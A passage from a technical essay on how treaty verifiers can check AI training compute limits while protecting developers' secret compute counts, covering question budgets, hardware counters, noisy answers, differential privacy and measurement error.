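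If a treaty tries to protect individual models by allowing questions only about the total compute of two or more, the answers can still reveal the compute of a single model. Suppose they show that models A, B and C together used between 6.0 and 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and that B and C together used between 3.1 and 3.2 × 10^26. Model A then used between 2.8 and 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, although nobody asked about A alone. A budget therefore has to cover everything that the answers to the permitted questions reveal in combination.

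Denning and colleagues do mention an effective defence, which is to divide the database into fixed blocks of records and allow only questions about whole blocks. Carefully chosen questions can then isolate a block but never a person. Bins for compute follow the same principle.

### Where a limit can be enforced

The simplest way to limit the number of questions is to write the limit into a treaty. Only the developer can produce the proofs, so it can enforce the limit by citing the treaty and refusing further proofs. This works as long as the developer is free to refuse. A government that controls access to its market could privately press the developer for an extra proof, and the other parties to the treaty might never find out.

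A closed list of provable statements makes it harder to narrow down a secret value through repeated threshold proofs. The parties agree on a few proof programs, each with its threshold built in, and accept proofs only from those programs. *AUDIT*, a design for overseeing secret court-ordered surveillance, is a precedent outside AI. Judges, law enforcement agencies and companies publish cryptographic commitments to their actions and prove in zero knowledge that they followed the rules. The designers can control how much information the proofs reveal by making the proven statements more or less specific.

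A closed list restricts only those who use the agreed programs. A developer that gives in to pressure can write a new program to prove any other true statement about the same committed number. The developer can prevent this by destroying the random string it mixed into the number before fingerprinting it, because any new proof about the fingerprint requires that string.

A monitoring device can also count the questions. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, the guarantee processor signs claims about an AI chip's work, so it could refuse to sign after a set number of comparisons. Ansari describes a similar mechanism for limiting computation, in which security blocks on a chip hold a usage allowance that falls with each authorised operation. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100 chip. A question counter would be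 far simpler, because it would change only when someone asks a question.

The question counter must keep its total when the device restarts, even though the device's FLOP log begins a new session after each power cycle. It must also count questions per model rather than per device, or a verifier could get around the limit by questioning each of the thousands of devices in a cluster. Even then, it counts only the answers devices give, not what inspectors learn in other ways.

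### Rules that change later

Hardware that enforces a list of permitted thresholds can usually also accept a new list. Petrie and Aarne want their devices to accept an update only if enough stakeholders, named in advance, authorise it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could stop working unless they receive new firmware regularly, for example every three months. Regular updates would keep security fixes current, but a three-month schedule would also give verifiers four chances a year to add a threshold after seeing earlier answers. Eight well-chosen additions could narrow a finished model's compute count from a range of 10^24 to 10^28 to within 4%.

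A new rule can allow new questions about old activity as long as the records exist. A published fingerprint of a compute count does not expire, and Baker and colleagues describe chips that log traces of their activity for later confidential analysis. Tightening the rules again would not undo the disclosure, because the verifier keeps what it has learned. *Learning is Change in Knowledge* (Askarov and Chong, 2012) studies systems whose secrecy rules change over time, and accordingly defines security by what an observer knows.

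The treaty could freeze each model's list of thresholds when its training ends, so that new thresholds apply only to later models. It could also set a date after which the developer may delete the detailed logs and keep only the signed answers. Inspectors would then find it much harder to prove a violation discovered after that date.

If several parties must approve each update, no government can add questions alone. Baker and colleagues recommend multi-party approval for enforcement actions, and the same reasoning applies to new questions. Such approval offers little protection if all the approving governments want to know the same secret, so the developer's own government needs a veto. Approval also doesn't reduce how much each question reveals.

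Packaging security fixes with new thresholds weakens the veto, because a government that blocks the thresholds also loses the fixes, and its chips may stop working. Petrie and Aarne allow different kinds of update to need approval from different stakeholders, so a treaty could separate the two. They also allow updates to change the rules for approving later ones. A majority could use such an update to abolish the veto, so changes to the approval rules should require unanimity.

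### Follow-up questions

The main argument against tight limits is that inspectors learn what to ask from the answers they get. If a developer reports surprisingly little compute for a very capable model, an inspector wants to ask more questions, and a rule that forbids them protects dishonest developers as well as honest ones. A dishonest developer also has less reason to be careful if it knows the inspector has no questions left.

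An inspector who suspects a false compute count gains little from further threshold questions, such as whether it is above 5 or 7 × 10^25, because the developer would prove those answers from the same false number. A narrower range does help if the inspector can compare it with physical evidence, such as power use or chip-hours. Otherwise, the useful follow-ups are about how the developer arrived at the number. The inspector could ask to re-run a sample of the declared work and report only whether it matched. An honest developer would expect to pass, so the result would reveal almost nothing about the count. However, re-running the work requires a data centre that both sides trust.

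If an inspector needs more thresholds, the treaty could keep one of the three questions in reserve, or release extra ones when an agreed sign of trouble appears. Suppose a suspicious answer unlocks seven more questions, and one honest developer in twenty triggers them by accident. The extra questions leak at most 0.35 bits per honest developer on average, but a developer that triggers them will have answered ten questions, enough to reveal its count to within 1%. The parties should define the trigger in advance and require several governments to confirm it, because otherwise a verifier could claim suspicion whenever it wanted more answers.

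Domestic regulators can have looser limits if the law binds them to secrecy and they publish only whether the developer complied. Their questions then don't count toward the limit for rival governments, as long as the answers stay inside the agency. If the regulator shares the answers with an ally or loses them in a breach, the questions count in full.

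## Noisy answers and differential privacy

Bins and budgets restrict what a verifier may ask. A developer could instead answer every question but randomly make some answers wrong, so that no single answer is conclusive. Suppose the developer gives the true answer 75% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise, choosing independently each time. The verifier knows these odds but not which answers are wrong.

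If each answer has fresh noise and error rate p, it carries at most 1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) is the Shannon entropy of a yes/no outcome with probability p. For p = 0.25 that is 0.19 bits. Finding which of 1,024 equally likely parts of a range holds the secret takes 10 bits, so the verifier can still find it but needs about 53 answers instead of ten exact ones.

### Searching with unreliable answers

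Plain halving works badly here because all ten answers would be right only 5.6% of the time, and one early mistake sends the search into the wrong half permanently. The verifier could ask each question 23 times and use the majority answer, which is wrong less than 0.5% of the time. That takes 230 questions for a 95% chance of finding the right part.

A verifier that keeps track of its doubts needs far fewer. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, describe a method that, with 75% reliable answers, works like this:

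1. Give every part of the range the same weight.
2. Ask about the threshold that has half the total weight on each side.
3. Multiply the weights on the side that the answer favours by 1.5, and those on the other side by 0.5.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the questions run out or one part has nearly all the weight.

For a range of 10^24 to 10^28 FLOP, the first threshold is 10^26 FLOP. An answer of "at or above" puts 75% of the weight above that threshold. The next threshold is 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^27 because the verifier allows for the first answer being wrong. If it was wrong, later answers gradually move the weight back below 10^26.

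Burnashev and Zigangirov studied this problem in 1974, in a paper that was available only in Russian until recently. Their method finds the right one of n parts, with a failure chance of δ, after an average of at most

(log2(n) + log2(1/δ) + log2((1 − p)/p)) / (1 − H(p)) questions.

With 1,024 parts, a 25% error rate and a 5% failure chance, the 1974 bound is about 84 questions. *Noisy (Binary) Searching* (Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, 2025) replaces the bound's third term with 3. This helps when errors are rare, because the older term grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. At a 25% error rate, the newer bound is slightly worse, at 92 questions. Gretta and Price prove a lower limit that comes to about 45 questions here for any method with the same success rate, so the simple estimate of 53 is realistic.

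Noisier answers make the search longer. If answers were right only 55% of the time, each would carry 0.007 bits and the verifier would need about 1,400 of them. Collecting that many would be impractical for an inspector who requests proofs by letter, but a program that requests them automatically could do it fairly easily.

### Errors that cluster around the secret

A developer might add the random error to the count itself and compare the result with the threshold. The answer is then almost always right when the threshold is far from the true count x, but little better than a coin flip when the threshold is close to x.

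Karp and Kleinberg (2007), in *Noisy binary search and its applications*, analysed this case as a row of biased coins, sorted by their chance of landing heads. Each threshold is a coin, and each answer is a flip, with heads meaning "at or above". The verifier looks for the threshold where the chance of heads crosses 50%, which is x itself if errors in both directions are equally likely. Karp and Kleinberg proved that, up to a constant factor, the best method needs log(n)/m² flips, where m is how far from 50% the chance of heads may be at the threshold the search returns. Halving m therefore quadruples the number of questions.

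Constant factors matter a great deal to a verifier with a limited number of questions. Gretta and Price estimate that the better of Karp and Kleinberg's two algorithms would beat simple repetition only when n exceeded about 10 to the power of 10^11. In a test with a billion coins, simple repetition needed 2.3 times as many flips as Gretta and Price's own method.

Repetition removes small errors in the count even faster. In a variant of their hospital example, Boreale and Pampaloni let the source add −1, 0 or +1 to a patient's age at random. This reduces the leakage from one two-question strategy only slightly, from 2.45 to 2.31 bits. If the source draws a new offset for every reply, an attacker who hears both 64 and 66 knows the patient is 65, and ten replies include both extremes 97% of the time.

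### Noise drawn once and kept

A developer can prevent this averaging by drawing the error once and reusing it for every answer. Suppose the true count is 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the developer multiplies it by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.25, which happens to be 1.2. It then uses the result, 3.6 × 10^26, to answer every question. Binary search finds 3.6 × 10^26 to within 1% after ten questions, but never finds the true count. A verifier that knows the limits on the factor can infer that the true count lies between 2.9 and 4.5 × 10^26, and further questions cannot narrow that range.

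The developer has to apply the same shift to every threshold. If it instead randomly chose whether to answer each threshold correctly and stored each choice, repeating a question would reveal nothing new, but the verifier could ask about 23 thresholds within 1% of one another and take the majority answer.

A developer should also use the same shift for related secrets, such as the counts for different versions of a model. If a fine-tuned model's count differs from the original's by a known ratio, a new shift would give the verifier a second reading of nearly the same number. With ten such versions, each with its own shift, averaging cuts the typical error by a factor of about three.

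If the developer reuses the same noise for every answer, that noise hides the secret value x only as well as its spread allows. *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) notes that turning a noisy value into a yes/no answer loses information. This loss helps the developer for the first few questions, but a verifier who asks enough questions still recovers the noisy value.

### Differential privacy

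Differential privacy gives a way to choose how much noise to add. It comes from research on databases, where exact statistics can expose individuals, as two salary totals exposed Professor Dodd's pay.

The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork proposed randomising the answers so that any one person's record makes little difference to them. Under the definition in *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow*, by Alvim, Andrés and colleagues, a system satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two databases that differ in one person's record, any answer is at most e^ε times as likely under one as under the other. At ε = 0 the answers don't depend on the data, so they are useless. Larger values of ε allow more accurate answers but give less protection.

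A secret compute count has no individual records, so the designer has to decide which counts are "neighbours" that must produce similar answers. The strictest choice is to make every pair of possible counts neighbours. *A Graph Symmetrisation Bound on Channel Information Leakage under Blowfish Privacy* (Edwards, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2020) studies a looser framework that lets the designer list the pairs to protect, such as all salaries within a certain distance of each other. For compute, neighbours might be counts within 10% of each other. A rival would then struggle to tell 3.0 × 10^26 from 3.3 × 10^26 but could easily tell 10^25 from 10^26. The protection fades gradually, because the probability of a given answer may differ by a factor of up to e^(εd) between two counts that are d steps apart.

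The answers that are right 75% of the time satisfy the strict version. For two counts on opposite sides of the threshold, the chances of hearing "at or above" are 75% and 25%. Their ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. If the verifier repeats the question and the developer draws fresh noise each time, the ratios multiply and the values of ε add:

| Fresh answers to the same question | Largest ratio | ε | Certainty if all answers agree, starting from 50% |
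|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.1 | 75% |
| 2 | 9 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 3 | 27 | 3.3 | 96% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 11.0 | 99.998% |

A developer that wants a fixed total ε therefore has to divide it among the answers, which makes each one noisier. If the developer stores the first answer and repeats it, ε stays at 1.1.

### The link to min-entropy leakage

A limit on ε also limits min-entropy leakage, the measure based on guessing the secret in one try. Suppose the secret has v equally likely values, all neighbours of one another. For each value, look at the answer that most favours it, and call the largest probability involved M. Alvim and colleagues show that one can rearrange the table of answer probabilities, without changing the leakage or the privacy guarantee, until every value has its own favoured answer with probability M. The other v − 1 answers in the same row must each have a probability of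 at least M/e^ε. A row cannot add up to more than 1, so

M + (v − 1) × M/e^ε ≤ 1.

The verifier's chance of guessing correctly rises from 1/v to at most M, which gives

leakage ≤ log2(v × e^ε / (v − 1 + e^ε)) bits.

For ε = ln 3, the limit is 1.58 bits with 1,024 possible values and 0.58 bits with two, which is exactly what one 75% reliable answer leaks. An example with six cities from Alvim and colleagues also reaches the limit. The system names the true answer with probability 2/7 and each of the others with probability 1/7, so e^ε is 2. The chance of a correct guess rises from 1/6 to 2/7, a leakage of 0.78 bits.

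The limit is weaker if only nearby counts are neighbours. Edwards and colleagues prove that leakage is then at most ε times the number of steps between the two most distant values, divided by ln 2 to convert it to bits. For example, 1,024 parts might cover 10^24 to 10^28 FLOP, with ε set at 0.1. If all counts within a factor of two are neighbours, the ends of the range are 14 steps apart and the limit is 2.0 bits. If only adjacent parts are neighbours, the ends are 1,023 steps apart and the limit is 148 bits, which is useless because the secret holds only 10 bits.

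Low leakage does not guarantee differential privacy. An exact threshold attestation leaks at most one bit, but it is not ε-differentially private for any finite ε, because the probability of an "at or above" result is 1 for some counts and 0 for others.

### Charging only for the crossing

Dividing ε among monthly reports on a running total adds a lot of noise to each one, even though most of the answers will be "below". The sparse vector technique, a standard method in differential privacy, uses ε mainly for the report that announces a crossing. Suppose that a limit is 10^26 FLOP, that ε = 1, and that two compute histories are neighbours if their running totals never differ by more than 10^24 FLOP. If that amount is one unit, the limit is 100 units.

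1. Before the first report, the developer shifts the limit by a random amount and keeps the shifted limit secret.
2. Each month, it adds a fresh random error to the running total.
3. If the noisy total is below the shifted limit, it reports "below" and continues.
4. The first time the noisy total reaches the shifted limit, it reports "at or above" and stops.

The random amounts follow a Laplace distribution, in which the chance of an error larger than t is e^(−t/b) for a chosen scale b. The scale is 2 units for the shifted limit and 4 units for the monthly errors.

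The whole series satisfies ε = 1, however many times the developer reports "below". Suppose the true totals had been up to one unit higher. Raising the shifted limit by one unit would keep every "below" answer the same, however long the run, and that higher limit is at most e^0.5 times less likely. The final "at or above" needs one more adjustment, which changes the probability by another factor of at most e^0.5. To report a second crossing, such as 10^27, the developer starts again with new noise, which adds another ε to the total privacy loss.

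Dividing ε = 1 equally among 60 monthly reports would require errors with a scale of 60 units in each report, whereas the sparse vector technique still uses a scale of 4. Its accuracy gets somewhat worse over time because every report is another chance for a large error. Over twelve reports, there is a 95% chance that the combined errors never exceed about 23 units, or 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

This does little to hide the crossing date. The typical combined error is about 6 units, or eight to ten days of computing for a run that passes 10^26 FLOP in its fifth month, so a rival's estimate of the month will usually be right or off by one. To hide the month, the developer would have to treat histories that differ by a whole month's compute as neighbours. One unit would then be up to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the monthly errors would have a scale of 10^26 FLOP, as large as the limit.

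### Releasing a running total

Some agreements might need the total itself, updated every month. Researchers call this setting continual observation and aim for one privacy guarantee that covers the whole series. Adding fresh noise to each total is inefficient, because the first month's compute is part of every later total and each report exposes it again.

The standard solution adds noise to the totals for blocks of months. For eight months, the developer computes a noisy total for each single month, each pair (1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8), each half (1–4, 5–8) and the whole period. It draws noise once for each of these 15 blocks. To report the total after seven months, it adds the noisy totals for months 1–4, 5–6 and 7. Each month appears in only four blocks, so the developer divides ε by four instead of eight.

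The advantage of blocks over fresh noise grows with time. Over 64 months, each month appears in seven blocks, while fresh noise would expose it up to 64 times. If neighbouring histories differ by one unit in a single month and ε = 1, the typical error in a total is at most 24 units with blocks and 91 with fresh noise.

Once the developer has released a noisy total, threshold questions about that noisy total reveal nothing more, even in an adaptive search, because the verifier can work out the answers itself. The noise hides small changes in one month's compute, but a rival may care more about the total. An error of 2.4 × 10^25 on a total of 3 × 10^26 is 8%, so the rival learns far more than it would from a bin spanning a factor of ten.

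### False accusations and missed breaches

Statisticians can usually tolerate a few wrong answers, but in verification a wrong "at or above" is a false accusation and a wrong "below" is a missed breach. The parties can reduce the harm by agreeing on a tolerance zone, a range of counts around the limit in which either answer is acceptable.

Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP and the zone runs from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The developer multiplies its count by a random factor before the comparison, and the parties choose the noise so that answers at the edges of the zone are wrong 1% of the time. With Laplace noise on a logarithmic scale, a count that differs from the limit by a factor of f then gets the wrong answer with probability 0.5 × f^(−5.64):

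| True count (FLOP) | Chance of "at or above" |
|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10^25 | 0.02% |
| 5 × 10^25 | 1% |
| 8 × 10^25 | 14% |
| 10^26 | 50% |
| 1.25 × 10^26 | 86% |
| 2 × 10^26 | 99% |
| 4 × 10^26 | 99.98% |

At a 1% error rate, testing a hundred honest models that each used 5 × 10^25 FLOP would carry a 63% chance of at least one false accusation. An "at or above" answer should therefore lead to an inspection, and any penalty should depend on what the inspection finds.

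A regulator may also refuse to accept that half of all models exactly at the 10^26 limit pass as "below". It could compare the noisy count with 5 × 10^25 instead, which would catch 99% of models at the limit. But a developer that wanted to keep its risk of a false accusation to 1% would then have to stay at or below 2.5 × 10^25, a quarter of the legal limit.

These errors give the developer little secrecy. For two counts 10% apart, the probabilities of any given answer differ by a factor of at most 1.7, so the noise blurs small differences. But if the verifier initially considers all counts from 10^24 to 10^28 equally likely on a logarithmic scale, a single answer still leaks 0.93 bits, compared with 1 bit for an exact answer. The noise helps only when the verifier asks further questions close to the true count. Coarse bins prevent those questions without making any answer wrong, so they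 suit a finished training run better.

### Who draws the noise

A developer above the limit would gladly claim that its random factor happened to be a small one. It must therefore be unable to choose the noise, and it has to prove that it used the noise it was given. A textbook method for generating random numbers between parties who distrust each other can provide this:

1. The developer picks a random number and commits to it.
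2. The verifier sends the developer a random number of its own.
3. The developer combines the two numbers and converts the result into noise with an agreed formula.
4. The developer gives a zero-knowledge proof that it followed these steps and that its committed count, with this noise, is at or above the limit, or below it.

The developer can't steer the result because it committed first, and the verifier can't subtract the noise because it never sees the developer's number. But the developer learns the noise before it has to answer, so it could withhold its answer after an unfavorable draw. The rules therefore have to treat a missing answer at that stage as "at or above". They should also require a single draw for all verifiers, because separate draws would let the verifiers pool their answers and average out the noise.

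Rounding in software can break the guarantee. Edwards and colleagues warn that limited precision can make an answer impossible under some secrets when it should only be unlikely, so a verifier who sees that answer can rule those secrets out. They recommend noise that takes only discrete values. This suits zero-knowledge proofs, which usually work with whole numbers.

### Errors in physical measurements

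Estimates of compute from physical sensors are uncertain even if nobody adds noise. Kimpson and colleagues studied a verifier that has only a power meter and a check on the declared number format. In their worst case, a machine that declares work worth 42% of its capacity could have done anything from that amount to 158% of capacity, which is 3.8 times as much. (The total can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format.) They also ran pairs of workloads that drew the same energy. In the widest case, one workload did nearly three times as much computing as the other.

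Most of the uncertainty in these ranges arises because the energy used per operation depends on the data, the number format and the chip's settings, all of which the developer controls. Measuring for longer does not remove this uncertainty. The ranges do not include ordinary meter error, which Kimpson and colleagues set to zero because random errors average out over a long measurement. Like fresh noise, such errors only delay the verifier.

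A verifier whose estimate spans a factor of 3.8, from 5 × 10^25 to 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, cannot tell whether a run passed 10^26 FLOP. An exact count removes this uncertainty. A counter on the chip adds up whole operations, the developer commits to the total, and the proof compares two whole numbers, the total and the limit, so the answer is right even if the count is one operation below the limit.

A developer should not rely on sensor error to protect its secret. The verifier has the meter reading, so it can calculate the range of possible values without asking any questions, then narrow that range with other evidence such as chip counts or a re-run of the declared work. The verifier also cannot assume the error is unbiased, because a developer that controls the energy used per operation can push the estimate in the direction it prefers.
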